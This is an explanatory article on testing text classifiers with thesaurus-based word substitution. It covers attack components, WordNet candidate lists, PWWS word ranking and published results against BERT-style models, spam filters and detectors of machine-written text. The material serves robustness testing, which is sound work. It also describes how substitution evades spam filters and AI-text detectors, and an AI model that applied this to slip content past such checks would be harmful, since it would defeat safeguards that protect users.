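# Testing text classifiers with thesaurus-based word substitution: building attack sets and controlling the substitution rate

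## What a word-substitution test measures

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. A spam filter separates unwanted messages from legitimate ones, a sentiment classifier separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and other classifiers sort news stories by subject or estimate whether a person or a machine wrote an essay. Most classifiers learn from texts that somebody has already labelled with the right category. Given a new text, the classifier scores each category and returns the one with the highest score.

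Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy, the share of texts in a separate test collection that it labels correctly. High accuracy does not show how much the classifier's answers depend on particular words. To find out, a tester can replace some words in a test text with synonyms and run the classifier again. If the substitutions preserve the correct label, the classifier's answer should not change.

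The correct label for the film review "I highly recommend this film; the acting is great and the plot is easy to follow" is positive. A thesaurus lists "movie" as a synonym of "film", and no reader would call the review less favourable with "movie" in place of "film". A classifier that labels the original positive and the new version negative has therefore made a mistake. The tester doesn't need anyone to label the new version, because the original label still applies. Real classifiers make this kind of mistake. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents an open-source toolkit for such tests, gives the example of a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but when "spotless" replaced "perfect", it rated the phrase negative with 100% confidence.

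The classifier under test, usually called the victim model in papers on attacks, is the model whose robustness the tester measures. The source text is the unaltered review. An attack set is a collection of altered texts, each paired with its source text and the source text's label.

Whether a substitution changes the correct label depends on the task as well as the words. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that sorts medical articles by study type. Changing "colorectal cancer" to "large intestine cancer" doesn't affect the correct label, and neither does changing it to a bladder cancer, because a case-control study is still a case-control study whichever disease it covers. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues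 (2020) imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but may change its correct label.

### Adversarial examples in images and in text

An altered text that makes the classifier fail is an adversarial example. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines adversarial examples as modified test samples that stay similar to the original but change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, add that the model must have classified the original correctly, which excludes ordinary errors. Let x be a source text with correct label y, and let F(x) be the classifier's prediction. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if F(x) = y, F(x′) ≠ y, and x′ passes every similarity or quality test the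 tester has set.

Researchers first studied such examples in image classification, where it is easier to keep the altered input similar to the original. A program can shift the brightness of every pixel by an amount too small for anyone to see. Because pixel values form a continuous range, it can also use calculus to find which tiny shifts raise the classifier's error fastest. Words don't form a continuous range, so there is nothing halfway between "film" and "movie". Classifiers turn each word into a list of numbers, but Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* that a small change to those numbers seldom gives the numbers for another word. Readers can also see any word substitution.

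Invisible changes to a text alter its characters but not its wording. An attacker can insert zero-width characters or replace a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. These changes can be reversed. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) used a simple clean-up routine that restored 97% of texts with zero-width characters byte for byte. It restored none of the texts with synonyms, because nothing in "movie" shows that the author first wrote "film".

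A tester who changes words has to decide how much change to allow, and that decision affects every result. A changed text can pass all the automatic tests and still be invalid, because a valid example must keep the source's meaning and correct label and read as acceptable language. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that 96% to 99% of the substitution attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning.

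### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues built their TextAttack toolkit on the observation that attacks on language software consist of the same four parts: a goal, a source of replacements, constraints and a search method.

The goal is a condition on the classifier's output. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong label. With only two labels, there is only one wrong label, so the two goals are the same. For the film review, that label is "negative".

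The source of replacements (called a "transformation" in the toolkit) supplies the words that can replace each original word. It can be a thesaurus such as WordNet, a large database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. Other attacks use the word's nearest neighbours in a numerical map of the vocabulary, or remove the word and have a language model fill the gap. The replacements allowed for one word in one text make up its candidate list. For "great", a thesaurus lists "excellent" but also "large", which belongs to another sense of the word and would turn the review into nonsense.

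Constraints are the tests that an altered text must pass for the tester to keep it. Morris and colleagues, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, sort them into four kinds and illustrate each with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks a constraint on meaning. "Shall I compares thee" breaks one on grammar, and a line full of misspellings breaks one on overlap, the share of characters that the two versions have in common. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but breaks a constraint on suspicion, because a reader would guess that somebody had tampered with the line. Other constraints limit which words the program may change. All the ready-made attacks in TextAttack leave stopwords such as "the" and "is" unchanged. In a test of spam filters for text messages, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives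 Spam SMS*, allowed changes only to the 500 most frequent keywords in spam. They also protected web links, email addresses and phone numbers, because a fraudulent message would be useless to its sender without them.

The search method determines which replacements to try, and in what order. Suppose eight of the sixteen words in the film review are eligible, meaning the rules allow their replacement and each has at least one candidate. If each has four candidates, there are five options per word, counting the original, and 5⁸ = 390,625 versions of the sentence. Trying every version is rarely practical for a sentence and infeasible for a page. Instead, the program may go through the words in order or at random, rank them by their influence on the classifier's answer, as Ren and colleagues' attack PWWS does, or keep a pool of altered texts and recombine the most promising ones.

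Separating the parts of an attack prevents the common error of crediting its search method with success that came from looser constraints. TextFooler, an attack that Di Jin and colleagues published in 2019, had a higher reported success rate than an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm because its constraints were looser. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under identical constraints, the genetic algorithm did better. Readers therefore need to know what changes an attack was allowed to make to the text before they can interpret its success rate.

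### Fixed-rate sets and search-based attacks

A tester can use these parts to build a fixed-rate set, which is an attack set made by replacing a preset share of words without querying any classifier. A tester can also build a search-based attack, a procedure that queries a classifier and keeps replacing words until the classifier's answer changes or the procedure reaches a limit.

*IndicDetect* (2026), a study of detectors of machine-written Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, uses the simplest fixed-rate procedure. The program independently replaces each word in the synonym dictionary with probability p, choosing among that word's synonyms with equal probability. The film review has eight such words, so with p set to 0.25, the program replaces two on average. One run might produce "I highly recommend this movie; the acting is great and the plot is simple to follow." The procedure doesn't use a classifier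 to choose the replacements, so the same set of altered texts can test any number of classifiers.

Such a set measures average sensitivity to rewording, which is how often a classifier's answer changes when words are changed for reasons unrelated to it. The effect is often modest. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) reports an accuracy loss of only 2.4% under random synonym substitution. In *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026), which covers the detection of machine-written text, accuracy fell gradually as the share of eligible words replaced from WordNet rose. However, random draws from a thesaurus only roughly approximate how people reword text; a human editor, for example, would not replace "great" with "large" in a review of acting.

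A search-based attack measures how often a classifier fails when someone searches for inputs that make it fail. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, attacked a BERT classifier of film reviews with a genetic algorithm that stops once the label flips or a set number of rounds has passed. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 19.5%, with 20.7% of the words changed. Part of that fall reflects damage to the texts, because the attack did not require the changed text to keep a similar meaning. In one text it produced when attacking a different classifier, tears "cascade over per screen".

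Ren and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how much guidance improves a search. They attacked a convolutional network (CNN), a classifier that picks up short runs of words, on long IMDB film reviews. Choosing words and synonyms at random cut its accuracy from 86.6% to 45.4% and changed 22.0% of the words. PWWS cut it to 5.5% and changed only 3.8%. Even the random version used the classifier's answers, since it kept replacing words until the answer changed. It was therefore a poorly guided search rather than a fixed-rate set, which helps explain why its effect was so much larger than the 2.4% loss in the synonym-encoding study.

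The choice between average sensitivity and the search-based figure depends on whether the tester expects writers to try to deceive the classifier. Average sensitivity suits a program that sorts customer letters, since the people writing them have no wish to deceive it. For a spam filter, the search-based figure better reflects the risk, because spammers will rewrite a message until it gets through. Neither figure guarantees that the classifier will withstand word substitution. Even a failed search does not prove that no damaging version exists, because it has usually tried only a small fraction of the possible versions.

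Two scores summarise the outcome. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified source texts for which the attack produces a wrong answer. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Morris and colleagues report, for instance, that TextFooler reduced a small sentiment classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 2.2% under attack.

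### From film reviews to spam filters and detectors

Synonym attacks on text classifiers multiplied between 2017 and 2020. Early attacks targeted CNNs and also LSTMs, which read a text word by word while updating a memory. The test texts were usually film reviews and news stories. An attack using a genetic algorithm appeared in 2018, and PWWS and TextFooler in 2019. TextFooler also worked against BERT, which had by then overtaken the older designs. In 2020, new attacks used BERT itself to generate replacements, and the TextAttack toolkit let users run sixteen published attacks with one set of commands, including some that alter characters instead of words.

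By 2026 researchers were routinely using substitution to check classifiers in practical use, above all detectors of machine-written text. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition for such detectors, the synonym attack remained one of the three hardest to defend against, even though the teams had the code that generated it. Shill and Nandi later tested nine detectors on texts in which synonyms had replaced a median of 21% of the words. They set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of unaltered human texts. Binoculars, which compares the word probabilities of two language models, caught 74% of machine-written texts before substitution and 30% after. Machine text consists largely of highly probable words, and synonyms are usually less probable. Two detectors trained on labelled examples still ranked machine text above human text almost as well as before,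 but at the strict threshold the share of machine-written texts they caught fell from 24% to 16% and from 23% to 17%.

Word substitution had milder effects on spam filters and medical classifiers. Salman and colleagues sent spam messages to three phone apps, and word replacement lowered the accuracy of the best app, Mezo, from 89.6% to 72.5%. The accuracy of one openly available spam model rose from 78.3% to 85.2%, so a substitution can also push a text towards the right label. Ming and colleagues drew synonyms from a medical thesaurus and replaced 30%, 50% or all of the medical terms they had selected. Replacing 30% had a limited effect, which grew as they replaced more of the terms.

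### The order of the steps

The tester first uses the thesaurus to list candidate replacements for each word, keeping only synonyms that fit the word's sense in that text. The tester then chooses which words to replace, at random for a fixed-rate set or by querying the classifier in a search-based attack. Next, the tester sets the share of words to replace, or a maximum share, and states whether it refers to all words or only to eligible ones. People and automatic checks then determine whether the altered texts have kept their meaning and label, and the tester may lower the rate if too many fail. Before any training on altered texts, the tester splits the data so that a source text and all its versions are in the same set, either training or test. Finally, the tester scores the classifier.

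## Building the list of allowed replacements

The tester starts by building lists of candidate replacements, because later steps can only remove bad candidates. The candidates usually come from WordNet, Princeton University's thesaurus.

*WordNet* (Miller, 1995) defines a word as a pair consisting of a form (a string of letters) and a sense (one of its meanings). Two words are synonyms if they share a sense. WordNet groups synonyms into sets, usually with a short definition, so a form with three senses appears in three sets. In 1995 the database held more than 118,000 forms and 90,000 senses. Only about 40% of the words had any synonym. About 17% had more than one sense, but that figure understates the ambiguity of ordinary text, because common words tend to have many senses, such as the eight for the noun "flight".

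WordNet lists nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs separately, so "well" has an entry for each. It omits prepositions, pronouns and determiners such as "the". It also records antonyms, so a program can check that a proposed replacement is not an antonym of the original word.

Attack software still relies on WordNet. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) looks up synonyms in the copy supplied with NLTK, a free Python language-processing toolkit. A community of contributors now publishes an updated version, Open English Wordnet, every year. The 2025 edition moved proper nouns into a separate resource, and testers can download the edition with or without a selection of them. A test report should name the version used, because the candidate lists depend on it.

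### From a sentence to its candidate lists

A program first splits the text into words and punctuation marks, a step called tokenising, and tags each word with its part of speech. In the review "I highly recommend this film; the acting is great and the plot is easy to follow", "film" and "plot" are nouns. Both words can also be verbs, and the tags keep synonyms of the verbs off the nouns' replacement lists. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give an example of a replacement with the wrong part of speech. PWWS, the attack by Ren and colleagues, changed the headline "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides", replacing the verb "study" with the noun "bailiwick".

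Many attacks, such as *SEP-Attack* (2026), replace only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In the film review, that leaves "highly", "recommend", "is", "film", "acting", "great", "plot", "easy" and "follow". A stopword list removes "is". It also prevents a mistake PWWS made in the peptide story, where it replaced the article "A" with "amp", presumably because "A" is also the abbreviation for "ampere".

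The tester then protects words whose replacement could change the facts or the correct label. Names and numbers are the clearest cases. Ren and colleagues deliberately let PWWS replace a name with another of the same type, such as a place with a place. It picks the most frequent one that doesn't occur in texts with the correct label. In a news story, the new name may be real evidence for a different category, so a wrong answer would not show that the classifier mishandles synonyms. PWWS also changed the rating "1/10" in a film review to "1/7", and that alone turned a CNN's answer from negative to positive. Negations need explicit protection too, because taggers generally label "not" as an adverb, so a rule that admits adverbs would admit it.

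The words that determine the label vary by task. Ming and colleagues, who classified medical articles by study type, allowed replacements only in six groups of terms that seldom indicate study type: chemicals and drugs, anatomy, disorders, genes and molecular sequences, geographic areas, and physiology. They left words such as "randomized", which reveal a study's design, unchanged.

Sentiment is harder to separate from the rest of a text. In the film review, "highly", "recommend", "great" and "easy" all express the writer's opinion. A tester who protected all four would learn little beyond whether the classifier reacts to "movie" in place of "film". Allowing them to be replaced makes the test more useful, but their candidate replacements need more careful checking. For example, Ren and colleagues' attack changed an LSTM's prediction from positive to negative by replacing "funny" with "laughable",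 which many readers would take as an insult.

The program next has to identify the sense of each eligible word. HyperDic, an online dictionary based on WordNet, gives three senses for the verb "recommend": to express a good opinion of something, to push for something, and to make something attractive or acceptable. Open English Wordnet lists "recommend" and "commend" in the synonym set for the first sense, and "recommend", "urge" and "advocate" in a separate set for the second. HyperDic illustrates the second sense with a travel agent who advises against travelling on Thanksgiving.

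The reviewer is praising the film, so "commend" is the only synonym that matches the sense. A program that picked one of the three synonyms at random, regardless of sense, would pick "urge" or "advocate" two-thirds of the time. In "Its honesty recommends it", the verb means "make attractive or acceptable". That sense has no synonyms, so the verb would not be eligible for replacement.

WordNet has no method for choosing among a word's senses, as Miller acknowledged. NLTK includes a simple method, the Lesk algorithm, which picks the sense whose definition shares the most words with the surrounding text. It doesn't help with the film review, because none of the three definitions of "recommend" shares a word with the review. Miller also cites early experiments that used the vocabulary of a text's topic to choose the sense and were right only about 80% of the time. For a small attack set, a person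 can choose the senses by hand.

After looking up the synonyms, the program has to restore the inflection. WordNet stores base forms, and its interface reduces "went" to "go" before the lookup. For the sentence "My sister recommended this film", the program would look up "recommend", find "commend" and then have to produce "commended". Chiang and Lee generated such forms with the software package LemmInflect. The program may also have to correct a neighbouring word, such as the article when "a great film" becomes "an excellent film".

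The program should drop the original word from the remaining entries, including copies that differ only in capitalization. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework* gives changing "Average" to "average" as an example of synonym replacement. The program should also drop rare words. Ren and colleagues print a review in which random choices from WordNet replaced "sleep" with "quietus" and "story" with "taradiddle". A classifier that fails on such a text may do so only because those words were not in its training data. Requiring a minimum frequency in a large collection of ordinary text removes most rare words.

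Multi-word entries, such as "piece of paper" for "sheet", change the length of the text and complicate the substitution rate, so a fixed-rate set is simpler without them. Replacing one word of a fixed phrase in the source text can also destroy the phrase's meaning, as when "high school" becomes "tall school". In *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search* (2021), Yang, Liu and colleagues therefore look up each pair of neighbouring words first. If the pair has synonyms, their program replaces it as a unit, for example with "secondary school", and doesn't look up the two words separately. Even whole phrases can get poor replacements, and one of their examples replaces "machine learning" with "data mining". A tester who allows only single-word replacements can leave fixed phrases unchanged instead.

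### How often PWWS chose the right sense

PWWS skips the sense step and pools the synonyms of all a word's senses, so its list for "recommend" includes "urge". To measure the consequences, Chiang and Lee examined the 26,600 words that PWWS had swapped in 4,140 altered news stories that fooled a BERT classifier. The stories came from AG News, a collection with four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. For each swap, Chiang and Lee had NLTK identify the sense of the original word, then used WordNet to check whether the replacement belonged to that sense, belonged to another, or was only a different form of the same word, such as "recommendation" for "recommend".

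Only 20.2% of the replacements were matched-sense synonyms. Another 75.4% came from a different sense, and 3.8% were changes of word form, which Chiang and Lee consider mostly ungrammatical. In one story about the poisoning of the Ukrainian politician Viktor Yushchenko, the attack replaced "blood" with "lineage", so that a scientist analysed his lineage. An appendix divides the same 26,600 words slightly differently, with 16.2% from the matched sense, 73.2% from another sense, 3.9% changes of form and 6.7% in none of these groups. PWWS also took between 70% and 75% of its replacements from the wrong sense when it attacked a CNN, an LSTM and RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT.

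These figures cover only the replacements PWWS chose, which may be worse than the candidate lists as a whole. For each word, PWWS picks the candidate that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and a word that changes the meaning may well do that better than a true synonym. Replacements drawn at random for a fixed-rate set could give different percentages. The figures also include errors from automatic sense tagging, and some WordNet senses are so close that a synonym from the neighbouring sense would still work. These problems could shift the percentages considerably, but they would have to be very large to make most of the replacements valid.

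### Word vectors, sememes and masked models

Since many words have no synonym in WordNet, other attacks get their candidates elsewhere. TextFooler uses word vectors, lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which each word appears. Words with similar contexts get similar vectors, so a word's nearest neighbours can serve as its candidate list. But opposites also appear in similar contexts. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors.

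Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. The distance between two vectors is d = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The program moves the vectors so as to minimise the sum of three penalties:

- Each antonym pair adds max(0, 1 − d). A pair at distance 0.3 adds 0.7, and the penalty disappears once the vectors are at right angles.
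- Each synonym pair adds d, so the penalty shrinks as the two vectors come together.
- Each pair of words that were close neighbours at the start adds max(0, d_new − d_old). This discourages the program from separating them and so preserves information about words on neither list.

Mrkšić and colleagues gave the penalties equal weight and supplied 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs. The procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the correlation between GloVe's ranking and the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58.

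The main advantage of vectors is that they supply as many candidates as the tester wants for any word in their vocabulary. TextFooler takes the 50 nearest neighbours. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), which proposes a defence, likewise defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours. But words with similar vectors are not always synonyms, as with "afford" and "expensive", and somebody has to choose a similarity cutoff. Each word form also has only one vector, whatever its sense in the text. Burger (2025) makes this point in *Quantifying True Robustness* and adds that even "good" and "frog" will probably show some similarity. A thesaurus avoids graded scores, though its editors' reasons for including one word and leaving out another may still be unclear.

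HowNet, the thesaurus that Yang and colleagues combined with WordNet, labels words with sememes, which are minimal units of meaning. "Apple", for example, has the sememes "fruit" and "computer". Yang and colleagues accept a replacement if it has the same part of speech as the original and shares at least one sememe with it. This gives more candidates than WordNet does, but sharing a sememe is a much weaker relation than synonymy. The rule alone would allow any other fruit to replace "apple". In their worked example, the program's best replacement for "value" in "strategic value" was "love".

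Masked language models such as BERT learn to predict hidden words from the rest of the sentence. An attack can hide "great" in the film review and use the model's likeliest predictions as candidates. These usually suit the grammar and the context, but the method doesn't require them to keep the original meaning. Yang and colleagues point out that "good" and "bad" fit equally well after "the food was". An attack can also leave the word visible and use the model's predictions for its position.

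Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, compared these options. When the word was hidden, the predictions fitted the sentence but could be far from the original in meaning. When it was visible, they were mostly synonyms or other forms of the same word. The team then gave RoBERTa both versions of the sentence together and used WordNet to remove antonyms and unsuitable word forms. In a survey of 21 colleagues, respondents preferred this method's words in 44% of their answers and words from human annotators in 33%. The survey doesn't show that the replacements would preserve a text's correct label, because half the questions hid the original word and all of them were about suitability.

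*SLAM* (2026), a study of watermarks in machine-written text, used both WordNet and BERT to replace words. It describes the WordNet replacements as awkward and BERT's as fluent but vaguer than the originals. An automatic quality score fell further with BERT, but BERT also replaced more words because the WordNet procedure skipped any word without a synonym.

Chiang and Lee examined what such candidate lists contain. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in AG News stories, they generated one list of 30 candidates from counter-fitted vectors, one from BERT with the word hidden and one from BERT with the word visible. They then used WordNet to sort the candidates by kind. The table gives the average number of each kind in a list.

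| Source of candidates | Matched-sense synonyms | Synonyms from another sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitting kept antonyms out, but even its lists contained only about one synonym in the right sense for every five words looked up. BERT with the word hidden produced about one for every twelve. For "private" in a headline about a "Second Private Team" planning a space launch, the counter-fitted vectors returned "soldier" and "undercover", while BERT with the word hidden returned "google" and "baltimore".

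Attacks filter these lists before using them, but Chiang and Lee found the filters weak. Of the words TextFooler substituted into AG News stories when attacking BERT, 0.8% were matched-sense synonyms and 91% fell into the "everything else" group. On IMDB film reviews, the figures were 1.4% and 88%.

All these counts were judged against WordNet, with automatic tagging used to choose the correct sense of each word. No human readers checked the "everything else" group, which would include any acceptable replacement that WordNet doesn't list. The test may especially underrate counter-fitted vectors, because Mrkšić and colleagues took their synonym pairs from a database of paraphrases and used WordNet only for antonyms. The true share of usable candidates is therefore probably higher than the share in the table, although words like "google" and "soldier" make it unlikely that most of the lists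 were sound.

The standard can also be too lenient. Chiang and Lee treat belonging to the right synonym set as a minimum requirement, since a synonym with the right sense may still not fit the words around it. "I highly commend this film" meets the requirement but sounds stilted, because "commend" usually suggests formal or public praise.

### Specialist vocabularies and large language models

In technical fields, a specialist vocabulary can supply terms that a general thesaurus lacks. Ming and colleagues used a program called MetaMap to find the medical terms in each article, then took other names for the same concepts from the UMLS Metathesaurus, which links biomedical terms to concepts. These links largely prevent the confusion of word senses that led to bad replacements in PWWS, and the method handles terms of several words. But it leaves everyday words unchanged, and some entries are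 worded like catalogue headings. When the team exchanged one disease for another, "colorectal cancer" became "Malignant neoplasm of dome of urinary bladder stage IV". If a classifier makes an error after that substitution, the cause may be the phrase's style or length more than the change of disease.

Large language models can handle everyday words and consider the whole sentence, so they can match a word's sense and inflection in one step. *Conceptizer* (2026) splits the work among three of them. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each receive a sentence with one word marked and its part of speech, and propose up to 15 replacements. Their instructions require single words in the same grammatical form, and rule out direct antonyms and made-up compounds such as "celldeath". They also encourage loose near-synonyms, because the third model, gpt-oss-120B, judges the proposals afterwards.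 Separating proposal from judgment suits an attack set well, since a model prompted for broad coverage will inevitably propose some words that the tester has to reject.

A model that makes more substitutions doesn't necessarily make better ones. In *Learning to Substitute Words with Model-based Score Ranking* (2025), GPT-4o and LLaMA made considerably more substitutions than the paper's own model, but that model's second-choice words received the best scores on BARTScore, an automatic measure the paper uses as a stand-in for quality.

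The model that proposes the synonyms should also be independent of the classifier under test. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) includes, for comparison, an attack in which a language model rewrites a text with synonyms and then classifies its own version, repeating this up to twenty times until it gives a wrong answer. This is a search-based attack, so its texts can't serve as a fixed-rate set. To build one, the tester can have a different model propose the candidates, then save the lists so that others can reuse them even if the model's answers later change. Chiang and Lee advise anyone introducing a new source of candidates to have people judge its quality, or to count the kinds of words it supplies, as they did.

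## Choosing which words to replace

Once each eligible word has a candidate list, the tester needs a rule for choosing which words to change. The simplest rule is to pick words at random, which needs no classifier. The other rules submit altered texts to the classifier under test and use its outputs to find the words it depends on.

### Random selection

The program shuffles the eligible words of a text, takes the first ones up to the number the chosen rate requires, and draws a replacement for each from its candidate list. The eligible words in the film review are "highly", "recommend", "film", "acting", "great", "plot", "easy" and "follow". If the program replaces two of these eight words, each of the 28 possible pairs is equally likely.

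Drawing an exact number of words gives more even results than deciding separately for each word, and the difference matters most for short texts. If a review has eight replaceable words and the target rate is 25%, an exact draw always replaces two. Giving each word a 25% chance of replacement also changes two on average, but about one such review in ten would come out unchanged (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10), and about one in nine would have four or more changes.

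Six of the 28 pairs contain none of the review's four opinion words, such as "great". Such draws average out over thousands of reviews. With only a few hundred reviews, the tester should repeat the random draw several times and report how much the accuracy varies. Saving the random seed lets others rebuild the same set.

Choosing words at random often misses the ones that matter most to the classifier. If its answer depends on one word among a hundred eligible ones, a program that replaces ten at random will replace that word only one time in ten. This is acceptable in a test of ordinary rewording, since people who reword a text don't know which words the classifier relies on. A test of deliberate evasion needs a rule that takes those words into account.

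### How PWWS ranks words

PWWS, the attack by Ren and colleagues, is short for "probability weighted word saliency". It needs the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, as well as the label it returns. Let P(y|x) be the probability of the correct label y for the source text x. The attack has five steps:

1. For each word wᵢ, the program tries every candidate in turn and measures the fall in the correct label's probability, P(y|x) − P(y|x′), where x′ is the text with that one replacement. It keeps the candidate that causes the largest fall, ΔPᵢ.
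2. It then replaces wᵢ with a marker for an unknown word, giving the text x̂ᵢ. The resulting fall is the word's saliency, Sᵢ = P(y|x) − P(y|x̂ᵢ).
3. It converts the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1, using a formula called the softmax: φᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ).
4. It gives each word the score Hᵢ = φᵢ × ΔPᵢ and sorts the words from the highest score to the lowest.
5. It makes the chosen replacements in that order, checking the label after each one, and stops when the label changes or no words remain.

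The following table works through three words of the film review. The saliencies and the best falls are invented for illustration.

| Word | Saliency S | exp(S) | Weight φ | Best fall ΔP | Score H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recommend | 0.20 | 1.221 | 0.327 | 0.30 | 0.098 |
| great | 0.40 | 1.492 | 0.400 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| film | 0.02 | 1.020 | 0.273 | 0.05 | 0.014 |

PWWS replaces "recommend" first, although "great" has twice its saliency. Suppose the classifier gave the source text's positive label a probability of 0.90. Replacing "recommend" lowers this to 0.60, so the label is still positive and the program goes on to "great". If the two falls add up, the probability drops to 0.40, the label changes and PWWS leaves "film" unchanged. They may not add up, because PWWS measures every fall on the source text and doesn't measure again after each replacement.

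The fall in probability usually decides the order, and saliency matters mainly when two falls are close. Within one text, every saliency is the same P(y|x) minus a probability between 0 and 1, so no two can differ by more than 1. The largest weight is therefore at most e ≈ 2.72 times the smallest. In the example, the weight of "great" is only 1.46 times that of "film", while the largest fall for "recommend" is six times that for "film".

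Leaving out the softmax can change the ranking. Multiplying saliency directly by the fall gives 0.080 for "great" and 0.060 for "recommend", which reverses their order. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes the PWWS ranking as a product of this kind and doesn't mention the softmax, so it is safer to reimplement the attack from the original formulas.

The number of queries depends on the length of the text and of the candidate lists. With four candidates for each eligible word, the film review needs one query for the original, 16 for the masked versions, 32 for the candidates and one after each replacement. The total is a little over 50, while trying every combination would take 390,625.

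### What the 2019 comparison found

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with simpler rules that used the same WordNet synonyms. Their random attack replaced random words with random synonyms until the label changed. Another attack chose synonyms as PWWS does but replaced words in text order. A third ranked words by saliency alone. Each cell below gives the classifier's accuracy under attack, followed by the share of words replaced.

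| Texts and classifier | Accuracy before | Random | Reading order | Saliency only | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews, word-level CNN | 86.6% | 45.4% (22.0%) | 10.0% (15.1%) | 9.6% (14.4%) | 5.5% (3.8%) |
| IMDB reviews, two-way LSTM | 84.9% | 37.8% (17.8%) | 3.6% (4.3%) | 3.9% (4.7%) | 2.0% (3.4%) |
| AG News, character-level CNN | 89.7% | 67.8% (27.4%) | 58.5% (26.5%) | 62.5% (21.9%) | 56.3% (18.9%) |
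| AG News, word-level CNN | 90.6% | 74.1% (22.2%) | 60.7% (20.3%) | 59.7% (20.2%) | 56.7% (16.8%) |
| Yahoo Answers, LSTM | 92.0% | 74.5% (40.9%) | 62.5% (37.1%) | 62.5% (39.8%) | 53.0% (35.1%) |
| Yahoo Answers, word-level CNN | 96.0% | 82.1% (31.7%) | 69.2% (30.1%) | 66.7% (30.4%) | 57.7% (25.4%) |

Most of the accuracy loss on IMDB came from choosing the synonyms well. For the word-level CNN, using the classifier's probabilities to pick each synonym lowered accuracy from 45.4% to 10.0%, even though the program went through the words in reading order. Switching to the PWWS order lowered accuracy by only another 4.5 points. Its main benefit was reducing the share of words replaced from 15.1% to 3.8%.

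PWWS was much less effective on news stories, which have four categories, and on questions from Yahoo Answers, which have ten. It replaced between 17% and 35% of the words and still left accuracy above 50%. A likely reason is that many words in a news story indicate its subject, and so do their synonyms. A sports story still contains many sports terms after the program has replaced several of them.

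The results on newer classifiers are similar. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, ran PWWS against DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT). On IMDB, PWWS made DistilBERT mislabel every review that the classifier had labelled correctly, changing 5% of the words. It succeeded on 56% of reviews against DeBERTa. On AG News, it succeeded on just over 60% of stories against either classifier, changing 20% to 22% of the words.

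### Searching through combinations

PWWS fixes the order of replacements at the start. A full greedy search instead tests every candidate for every remaining word, makes the most damaging replacement, and then repeats the process. It can therefore account for how replacements interact, but it needs many queries on long texts. In a 200-word review with 100 eligible words and four candidates for each, PWWS needs about 600 queries for its ranking, while a greedy search that makes ten replacements needs about 3,800.

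Greedy search also never undoes a replacement. Replacing either "great" or "easy" in the film review might hardly affect the classifier, because the other word still expresses praise, while replacing both might change the label. Greedy search can miss such a pair because it keeps only the best single replacement each round. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several promising versions of the text each round, typically four or eight, and extending all of them.

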